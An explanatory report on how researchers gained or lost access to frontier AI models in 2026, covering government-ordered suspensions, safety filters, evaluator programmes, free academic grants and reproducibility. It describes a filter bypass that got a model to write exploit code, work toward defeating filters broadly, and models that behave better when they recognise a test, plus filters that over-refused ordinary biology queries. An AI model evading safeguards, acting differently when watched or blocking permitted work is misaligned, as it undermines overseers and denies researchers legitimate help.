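Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models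 off for everyone. This was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the method revealed nothing that an attacker could not get elsewhere. But this account comes from the company whose product was at stake, and the government has not published its own evidence in comparable detail.

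The government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also promised government testers, but not universities, earlier access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power.

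An order based on nationality could divide a laboratory. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American professor could have kept Fable 5 while a foreign doctoral student in the same office lost it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. With such controls, a similar order would interrupt less research overall, but only foreign researchers would lose access.

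The suspension also changed the system that researchers were studying. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A team that tested Fable 5 on software problems on June 11 and again on July 2 would have used the same model with different filters, so a difference between its scores might have come from the filters alone.

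### Whether universities were admitted

No university is publicly known to have received Mythos Preview. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* names the foundation itself and ten companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic said these included companies and nonprofits whose code others rely on but declined to name them, so a university could be among them.

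Any university admitted to Project Glasswing would probably have qualified because of its software, regardless of its research. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A university that maintains a widely used encryption library might qualify on this basis, but a computer scientist who wants to measure how well Mythos Preview finds flaws, or a linguist who wants to test it in Swahili, would not.

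These criteria make sense for a programme meant to protect software, but they also determined what outsiders could learn from it. The first partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws, which is valuable evidence about software security. They were not chosen to study how often the model makes things up or whether it treats users from different countries differently.

The government had to approve the release of Mythos 5 when it returned on June 26. Fortune (2026) described the recipients as US-based companies and federal agencies. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to restore access for the other partners, including those abroad.

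OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra through a programme called Daybreak Access. It promised the model to subscribers and API customers "in the coming days", according to its announcement as users quoted it in The AI Downside's *‘A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money’* (2026). It is unclear which organisations got the model first, how OpenAI chose them or whether any were universities. The delay mattered little to most researchers, but it matters more for work on a model's first effects, since the chosen organisations can publish tests while everyone else is waiting.

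### Identity checks and trusted users

Providers also ask individual customers to prove who they are. In April 2025, OpenAI began to require a government-issued ID from API customers who wanted some of its most advanced models. According to its help page *API Organization Verification*, one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check confirms the customer's identity and does not assess the research. Most academics can pass such a check, but someone in the laboratory has to give a company a copy of their passport or driving licence.

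The programmes for trusted users do judge it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two of them, both of which lift some of the filters:

- the Cyber Verification Program, for people who defend computer systems; and
- the Life Sciences Verification Program, for professional research and development in biology and medicine.

The first had so far provided Opus and Sonnet models with weaker cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models soon. The second offers Mythos 5.1, which is identical to Fable 5.1 apart from its filters. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the end of August. At that point only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a virologist in Nairobi or Zurich could not get it, whatever their credentials.

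eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported in June that Anthropic intended to extend access to verified academic and corporate researchers. Anthropic said at the time that the biology programme would start with a small number of researchers in basic and applied science from various organisations. The company also screens applications for its free research credits for biosecurity risks, and its decisions are final under its rules.

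Some researchers may have had to turn down access they were offered. Anthropic required all customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the filters. A university ethics board that had approved interviews with refugees on condition that no outside company stored the interviews could not accept this. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began exempting eligible enterprise customers, but these may not include doctoral students with ordinary API accounts.

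### What the filters block

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for potential harm. Classifiers have no information about who is asking or why, and much of biology looks the same whether the purpose is good or bad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

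Anthropic therefore set the filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless. It admitted that Fable 5 launched with "almost all biology queries blocked", which is the best evidence that the filters blocked legitimate research. On August 7, it released a new classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to another model. The reduction was mainly in health questions and basic biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

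At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate could be much higher among scientists. For example, if biologists accounted for 2% of sessions, the filters could reroute all of those sessions away from Fable 5 and add only 2 percentage points to the overall rate.

Individual complaints are weaker evidence. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected reports on the day after the launch that the model was refusing harmless questions. The AI Downside repeats a post by a researcher at a Swiss university whose AI assistant refused to continue as soon as the word "epidemiology" appeared. Only the provider has records of all blocked requests, so nobody outside the company can check how common such cases are.

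Security researchers have regained some access. Anthropic allows users to look for software flaws with Fable 5.1, and it expected about 60% fewer interventions per session from the model's cybersecurity filters in Claude Code, its programming tool. But it still reroutes requests for three tasks that academics who study attacks need to do: writing code that exploits a flaw, testing a system by attacking it, and scanning finished programs whose source code is unavailable.

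Rerouting also causes a problem for anyone who uses the answers as data. In June, Opus 4.8 answered almost all biology questions that people sent to Fable 5. By August 7, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 for this purpose, and after the update, Fable 5 answered many of the simpler questions itself. Researchers who sent Fable 5 the same basic biology question in June and September could therefore have received answers from two different models. They could detect this only if their program saved the rerouting notices.

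The filters also affect capability scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model, so the filters probably explain much of the gap, though chance may explain some. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Fable models scored zero on any task in which a filter intervened. An academic with a public account can therefore underestimate the model's capability, even if they measure the filtered product accurately.

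When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks with filters that blocked requests instead of rerouting them, the model made no progress. Anthropic says the same model without those filters has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. Anyone who wanted to check this claim needed the company's approval.

### Assessors inside the companies

A few outside organisations now have much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

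OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three others: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

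*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what an outsider with an ordinary account misses. Someone with access to the weights can trace how the model arrives at an answer, or train it further to look for abilities it does not normally show. Someone with access to the training data, internal documents and the company's own test results can examine how the company built the model and what it knew about the risks.

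This has become more important because, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish between a test and real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, researchers who see only its answers may conclude that it is safe. Someone inside the company may be able to compare the test with records of real use, or look for signs in the model's internal states that it recognised the test.

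Unlike the assessors, an academic with an API account can choose their own question and, if they follow the terms of use, publish without showing the company anything first. The assessors see more but have to let the company check their work for confidential information. Redaction can be legitimate, for example when a report describes a filter bypass that still works, but it can also remove details another team would need to check the finding.

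Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison helps explain the access but is misleading about who controls it. Government regulators employ bank examiners and send them in whether or not the bank agrees, while Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. An assessor who depends on that access may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings, even if the company cannot veto them.

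Government bodies also test models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's filters and, in a short first attempt, made some progress towards a method that would defeat them broadly. Anthropic has since promised US government testers early access and staff to work alongside them. Some public institutions therefore get access before release, but they are security agencies and institutes with their own priorities. Someone who wants to study how a new model affects pupils' writing or court translations has to wait for the public version.

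### Misuse and the choice of what gets studied

The case for restricting access is strongest where a single misuse could be catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious user substantial help unavailable elsewhere. An academic affiliation does not remove this risk, because an attacker can steal an account or disguise a dangerous project as ordinary research.

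In cybersecurity, restricting access was also meant to let defenders use the model first and repair flaws before other companies had equally capable models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without protections. This argument justifies giving early access to the people who maintain important software, but not making a university that studies such models wait longer than a bank, unless each additional user makes a leak or misuse more likely.

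Critics object to the power a company gains by choosing who gets access. They objected most strongly to Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research, which the company made visible after the protests in June. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would increase its lead by letting itself use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior".

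Ball's point is more about how the restrictions look than about the motives behind them, and the government's role in June shows that commercial interest cannot explain all of them. Howard's objection is harder to answer, because a company that restricts outsiders' research on how to build AI while continuing its own gains a commercial advantage, even if it sincerely wants to prevent misuse.

Selection also affects science unrelated to building AI. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its drug design work about tenfold. In blind comparisons, the company's own scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. The evidence for Mythos 5.1 is better because Anthropic sent the model's protein designs to two outside organisations. Nearly half of the designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%.

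Those laboratories could check the proteins, but they could not determine how well the model would have done on targets Anthropic did not choose. Biologists without approval could not try it on their own targets. The public record can therefore be misleading even when its results are accurate, because the company decides which experiments take place. If outside biologists had tried the model on a hundred problems and failed on most, readers would judge its successes differently.

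Restricting dangerous requests is easier to defend than restricting whole groups of people. Anthropic's August update moved in this direction by opening basic biology to everyone while keeping molecular design behind a check. For the research that remains restricted, it would probably be fairest for someone other than the company to decide who qualifies.

### Safe harbours and deeper access

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made that proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Companies' terms often forbid the behaviour that this requires, such as trying to make a model produce harmful text, so a researcher who does it risks losing an account or being sued. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to commit to two protections:

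- a legal safe harbour, under which they would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws; and
- a technical safe harbour, under which they would not suspend those researchers' accounts.

A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker when both send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers on the companies' behalf, and that researchers should be able to appeal against suspensions. They argued that the companies' own access programmes were no substitute, because the companies chose the participants and could favour sympathetic ones. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

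US law has offered researchers little help. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting research on AI bias and trustworthiness from the ban on circumventing technical protections. It found that researchers' main difficulties, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change. This supports the case for a technical safe harbour, because researchers who lose their accounts cannot continue their studies, even if they are sure to win in court.

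After the June suspension, Anthropic opened a narrower route for researchers, who can submit ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity filters through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate such methods by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. A shared scale could indirectly protect researchers. The Amazon finding preceded the withdrawal of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and the next team to find a minor weakness may hesitate to report it if a government could react the same way.

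*Structured Access for Third Party Research* proposed in 2023 that companies build research APIs that would give approved researchers more information and control than an ordinary account, without letting them download the weights. The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI offer some of this deeper access, but only to four organisations in total, none of them a university.

The European Union has gone furthest in setting out written terms for evaluators' access and protection. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, commits companies to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, in some cases including versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish their findings, if the evaluators meet conditions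 such as protecting users' data and following the company's disclosure procedure. The code is voluntary, and each company sets its own criteria for selecting evaluators.

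## Free access for scientists: the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began giving scientists free subscriptions. Most scientists want to use the public version of a model without spending grant money on it, and do not need to examine the model before its release.

On July 29, OpenAI promised 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) compares each place to a year of ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month. A successful applicant could invite four collaborators, so a full team of five received subscriptions worth about $12,000.

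Demand far exceeded the 10,000 seats in the first cohort. By August 10, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), more than 13,000 people had applied for up to five seats each, or as many as 65,000 in all. OpenAI put new applicants on a waiting list and held a lottery among eligible people who had already applied. If every team wanted all five seats, only about 2,000 of the 13,000 applicants could win.

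On November 16, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 researchers and announced 50,000 new grants, available first come, first served. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, so the new grants would cover 150,000 people if every team were full. Another 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had already joined, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026).

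The new grants are less generous. They provide ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan with lower limits than Pro, because OpenAI found that most people in the pilot would have stayed within those limits. The change disadvantages the heaviest users, who also tend to give ChatGPT the most ambitious work. OpenAI reported in July that among the top 20% of users in each field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among other researchers.

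### Who qualifies

Anthropic opened its own programme on August 27, with 10,000 seats on a Claude Team plan. The two companies' conditions are similar but not identical:

| | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, November | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| who can apply | faculty and postdocs | research faculty and postdocs | heads of research groups |
| institution | universities and colleges with a high level of research activity | eligible academic institutions | accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes |
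| fields | sciences, mathematics, engineering | seven listed fields | natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and related fields |
| earlier work | a recent preprint | research published in the past three years | no publication rule |
| people per grant | up to 5 | up to 3 | up to 25 |
| length | one year | up to 12 months | 12 months |

The seven fields in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* are mathematics, physics, chemistry (with materials science), biology, engineering, computer science, and earth and planetary science. The political scientists with 50,000 posts therefore cannot apply, and neither can historians, economists or most linguists. Researchers in these excluded fields often use language models to label texts or simulate human answers. A political scientist might still get a seat as a computer scientist's collaborator.

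Doctoral students cannot apply to either programme themselves. They need an invitation from someone who has a grant, so a student whose supervisor has no interest in AI gets no free access. Neither programme is open to independent researchers, company researchers, or anyone in a country that OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve.

OpenAI's original rule about earlier work was narrower than the current one. According to a letter to staff at the University of Oklahoma (2026), applicants needed a paper from the past three years on arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv, websites where scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal. An engineer who published only in journals was therefore ineligible. That engineer would meet the current rule, but a new postdoc who has published nothing still would not.

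OpenAI justified the programme by saying that the benefits of advanced AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". Yet its July rule favoured universities that already do a lot of research, which tend to be better funded. A lecturer at a small teaching college probably needed a free subscription more than a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, one of the first places to get access.

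### Lottery or queue

A lottery gives everyone who applies in time the same chance, while a queue favours people who hear about the offer early and are free to apply on the day it opens. Even staff at a large American university can hear late. The provosts at Oklahoma wrote to their staff on August 27. OpenAI had closed the first round to new applicants 17 days earlier, so anyone there who relied on the letter missed the lottery.

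That example also counts against the way OpenAI ran its lottery. The first round was open for only 12 days, so applicants had to act quickly to enter. OpenAI could easily have made the draw fairer by accepting applications for longer.

OpenAI replaced the lottery with a queue after feedback from researchers, EconoTimes reports. A queue is easier to plan around, since eligible applicants who come early enough get a place. People who had joined the waiting list in the summer also had an advantage in November, because OpenAI promised to send them instructions before opening applications to everyone else. This partly makes up for their earlier wait but puts newcomers further back.

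The order matters only if the grants run out. The November round has nearly four times as many grants as there were applications in the first 12 days of the summer, so everyone who qualifies may get one.

Neither method takes need into account. A professor whose department already pays for ChatGPT has the same claim as a postdoc whose university can't afford it. OpenAI could reserve some grants for researchers at universities with little money and award them by lottery. This would keep the draw simple and give some grants to people who would otherwise go without.

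### What a subscription does not pay for

Chat access helps scientists with their work, but they usually need API credit to build a large dataset. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in OpenAI's programme. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average participant's scientific messages. Participants mostly used ChatGPT as an assistant, as OpenAI intended.

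The places announced in July covered ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work (a version for longer projects) and the coding agent Codex. Codex can write a program that labels 50,000 posts, but the program would normally send its requests through the API, which OpenAI does not list among the benefits. Collecting the labels automatically from the chat application would conflict with OpenAI's terms for chat seats.

Anthropic's programme originally had the same gap. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) limits the discount to seats and excludes the API. But on October 7, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, although Claude subscriptions generally do not cover API use. The scientists' plan is a Team plan, so its members also get these credits.

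According to Anthropic's help page *Claude Team plan for scientists*, a Standard seat is free and comes with $20 of API credit a month, while a Premium seat costs $15 a month and comes with $100. This credit is in addition to the subscription itself. A laboratory pools the credit from all its seats, up to $500 a month. It can reach this limit with five Premium seats, for $75 a month, or with 25 people on free Standard seats.

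This makes Anthropic's offer much more useful than OpenAI's for generating data, though a lone researcher on a free seat gets only $20 a month. A large job may also have to be spread over several months, and the model may change in that time unless the laboratory requests a fixed snapshot.

Seat holders can also run some scripts without using API credit. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, these include agents built with Anthropic's toolkit and a command that sends Claude a prompt from a script. Both count towards the seat's ordinary usage limits. Digital Applied (2026), which tracks AI prices, estimated in May that heavy users of such scripts were getting 15 to 30 times as much from a subscription as the same money would buy at API prices. Anthropic had planned to end this arrangement on June 15 but paused the change, so a laboratory that plans a year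 of work around it is taking a risk.

### What a credit grant buys

For larger studies, researchers can apply to either company for API credits. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, for research on the responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society. OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with little money. The listed topics include fairness, misuse and how models work internally, but OpenAI welcomes other suggestions. The programme therefore serves some of the researchers who study AI itself. As Axios points out, the free ChatGPT seats were not intended for researchers who study AI.

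OpenAI reviews applications only in March, June, September and December, and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that successful applicants then wait four to six weeks for their credits. Someone who applies in early April may not be able to start until August. Recipients who change universities cannot take the credits with them, and OpenAI does not extend the deadline for using them.

Anthropic's AI for Science programme offers up to $50,000 per project. Anthropic says any researcher may apply, and it chooses applications on merit. The programme mostly supported biology at first, but since August it has also invited applications from other sciences.

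At the list prices used earlier for the political scientists' posts, Anthropic's credits would buy roughly the following:

| Credit | Posts labelled by Claude Fable 5.2 | Posts labelled by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20: one Standard seat, one month | 4,500 | 36,000 | 10 |
| $100: one Premium seat, one month | 22,700 | 182,000 | 54 |
| $500: a laboratory's monthly maximum | 114,000 | 909,000 | 271 |
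| $50,000: the largest project grant | 11.4 million | 91 million | 27,000 |

The last column uses the Princeton leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run. The most expensive agents cost about nine times as much, so the number of runs could be far lower.

OpenAI's $1,000 would pay for about 1.4 million classifications at GPT-5's cost per classification in the study of the verb "consider", about 540 average agent runs, or seven passes through the GAIA benchmark at the median price. It would not pay for a single pass with the most expensive agent.

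The grants are therefore larger than most teams need for ordinary labelling. The time the political scientists would spend on an application is probably worth more than the price of having Haiku label all their posts. For research on agents, $1,000 pays for a small pilot study, and $50,000 would have covered the full cost of the Princeton leaderboard.

But the leaderboard compared models from several companies, and each company's credits pay only for its own API. A team that wants to compare Claude, GPT and Gemini needs credits from all three companies or other funding. A team with credits from only one company will find it easiest to study that company's models. If many teams do this, donated credits will add to the concentration that Dong and colleagues found in their audit.

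### Public computers and university contracts

Researchers can also turn to public computing services. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource to give academics computing time and other resources from federal agencies and companies. Researchers in Europe can apply for time on the supercomputers of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the European Union and individual countries.

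A team with time on such a machine can run an open-weight model too large for its own hardware. Carly (2026) points out in *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI* that researchers who run a model locally never have to send their data to an AI company, which matters for interviews and medical records. The University of Oklahoma told its staff not to put protected health information into the free ChatGPT workspaces.

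OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT and Claude private, so access to a supercomputer does not help researchers study these models. Public bodies can provide the models only by paying for them or making agreements with the companies. OpenAI says it is working with the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission to bring its models to researchers at national laboratories and universities.

Universities can also buy access for everyone. UNSW Sydney, for example, is providing ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities, to more than 80,000 students and staff. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, accepts that such contracts can improve privacy and make access fairer, but warns that they become hard to leave because staff build their working methods around the product and the university connects its other systems to it. After a few years,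 changing provider means replacing these methods and connections as well as the subscription.

Smith proposes that a university run its own system for logins, security and permissions, and connect it to models from several companies. UNSW says it is developing an environment with more than one model. Such a system would suit data generation if researchers could choose an exact model version and see which one had answered. If the system switched between models to save money, or added hidden instructions, it could cause some of the same problems as an unofficial reseller.

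In September 2026, education ministers at a UNESCO meeting in Paris called for AI systems that outsiders can audit and for data that schools and universities can take with them when they change provider. They also want buyers to consider a system's total cost before adopting it. On October 27, British education providers published a joint statement asking AI companies to be more open about costs and governance. The statement also says that education and research must be able to adapt to new technology without unnecessary disruption or extra fees (Times Higher Education, *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs*, 2026).

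These demands would help universities budget for AI, which they cannot do without knowing what the same access will cost next year. Free seats do not solve this problem. Universities that negotiate together may have more influence than they would alone. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* mentions that Internet2, an American university consortium, is in discussions with Anthropic.

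Free plans for single laboratories can complicate such arrangements. Maryland's engineering school already has a Claude Team plan, and a laboratory that joins the scientists' programme gets a separate workspace. Its members have to switch between the two, and work saved in one is not visible in the other. Maryland still recommends the programme to most laboratories, because a group of ten saves about $2,400 a year.

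### After twelve months

These programmes benefit laboratories with little money by giving them a year's free use of an assistant that reads papers and writes code. With Anthropic's plan, they can also build a modest dataset. Participants in OpenAI's survey estimated that the same work would have taken them nearly twice as long without AI. The survey had no comparison group, and people who apply for free ChatGPT probably expect it to help, so the estimate may be too high. Even a much smaller saving would be worth having for free.

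Credits that last a year can expire before the research is finished. A doctoral project takes several years, and a journal may ask for more experiments long after researchers submit a paper. If their credits have expired by then, they have to find money to use the same model or explain why they can't run the experiments.

Anthropic's plan renews automatically at the price in effect at that time unless the laboratory cancels, though Anthropic promises to send a notice first. If it charged its regular Team prices, ten Premium seats would go from $1,800 a year to $12,000. Anthropic may also withdraw the discount during the year from a group that has not used Claude for 90 days, which could affect an ecology group that spends a season in the field.

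The companies have a commercial reason to offer free access, since a scientist who has organised a laboratory around Claude or ChatGPT is more likely to pay for it later. The offer can still be worthwhile, and a laboratory can reduce the risk of dependence by saving its prompts and outputs outside the company's workspace and occasionally testing whether an open-weight model could do the same job.

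### Studying the company that pays

A biologist who uses free ChatGPT to summarise papers has little reason to worry about who paid for it, but a researcher who uses OpenAI's credits to test whether ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice is in a more awkward position. OpenAI decides whether the proposal fits its research priorities and whether to grant more credits later. Researchers who apply for more are supposed to report their progress so far, so one who has found something embarrassing to OpenAI may hesitate to apply.

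There is no evidence here that OpenAI has turned anyone down for being critical, and its list of topics includes misuse and how models fail. But the pressure not to criticise the company exists regardless of what OpenAI does. It is greatest for the researchers the programme most wants to help, because a young researcher with no other grant may be unable to continue the work without the $1,000 that a well-funded laboratory can spare.

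Safety researchers also risk losing their accounts because of their work. According to the programme's FAQ, researchers banned for this reason should appeal to OpenAI, so the company under study also decides whether the study can continue.

OpenAI also reserves the right to study how participants use ChatGPT and to combine this with public data, though it publishes only aggregate results without names. Liao and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI or are paid by it, had access to messages that no outside team could have collected. They report that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. These scientists had signed up for a free subscription, and an independent team might have asked the same question of scientists who had not.

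Researchers can limit the conflict of interest by stating in the paper who paid for the requests and by using other money for the runs behind a critical finding. A public funder could do more by collecting credits from several companies and choosing the recipients itself. Researchers would then not have to ask a company for the credits they use to criticise it, and they could apply once for credits to compare rival models.

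## Codex and the attempt to rerun 18 studies

Researchers with grants or free credits still lose access to a model when its owner shuts it down. On Monday, March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its model for writing computer code, that Thursday.

Codex was based on GPT-3, and OpenAI had offered it since 2021 as a free, limited beta. Many researchers used it. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article from the week of the announcement, counted 96 computer science papers on arXiv with "Codex" in their abstracts. The count is a rough guide to use, since a paper can mention Codex without running it, and other papers may have used Codex without naming it in the abstract.

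*Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) warned that free access to Codex might not last, and published its model outputs as well as its code. The study with human participants for *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) was still under way, and losing Codex within days would have seriously compromised the results.

OpenAI spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick answered the complaints by pointing out that Codex had been a free, limited beta from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). That is a fair reply to a company that built a product on Codex, but it doesn't help anyone trying to check a published result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote, "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model" and promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers.

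### How long researchers kept Codex

Researchers had to fill in a form, and OpenAI decided who got access. It offered Codex only "for a limited period of time" and did not say how long.

Approved researchers could use code-davinci-002, one of the four Codex models, for about nine months after other researchers lost access. In July 2023, OpenAI set January 4, 2024 as the shutdown date for it and many older models. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) says that an earlier paper by the same authors had become difficult to reproduce because Codex was discontinued.

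Some Microsoft Azure customers kept the model even longer. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, anyone who had set it up there before July 6, 2023 could use it until June 14, 2024. But a team that first wanted to check a Codex paper in August 2023 was too late for Azure and needed OpenAI's approval.

### Four ways to lose a result

A shutdown is only one of the ways in which a result can become impossible to reproduce. The provider may change a model without changing its name. A version that nobody has changed may still give different answers to the same request. And the original authors may not have published their prompts or code. These problems need different remedies:

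| Problem | Money | Permission | Better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| the provider shut the model down | helps only if the provider sells private capacity | helps if the provider kept the weights | save the old answers, not the model |
| the provider changed the model under the same name | does not help | helps if the provider can restore the old version | can reveal the change |
| the same version gives varying answers | pays for repeated runs | does not help | show how much the answers varied |
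| the authors left out prompts or code | does not help | does not help | solve the problem |

### Changes under the same name

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect silent changes. Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to each API every hour, asked for one token in reply and recorded these numbers. They then compared the averages from two periods:

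S = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the first and second periods. Shuffling the replies between the periods shows how large S can get by chance, as in the tests of unofficial resellers. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices.

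Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the endpoints. Endpoints hosted by Fireworks changed at a rate of 2.2 times per year, so a six-month study using one of them would encounter about one change on average.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so Together AI's replacement of DeepSeek R1 was not an isolated case. This doesn't show that proprietary models change less often, because many APIs don't return the probabilities the test needs. Only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them.

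The test also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. Some of the 37 changes may have been too small to affect a study's conclusions, but a researcher would have to rerun part of the study to find out.

### Different answers from the same version

Providers process requests from many customers together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Chauvin and colleagues saw these fluctuations in GPT-4.1's probabilities for the same one-letter prompt throughout two weeks in August 2025. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny fluctuation can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then change.

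Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. They ran five models on eight tasks through APIs, ten times each, with settings that should have produced identical answers. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. The gap between the best and worst possible performance reached 70%, apparently calculated by choosing the best or worst of the ten answers to every question. None of the models gave consistent answers on every task.

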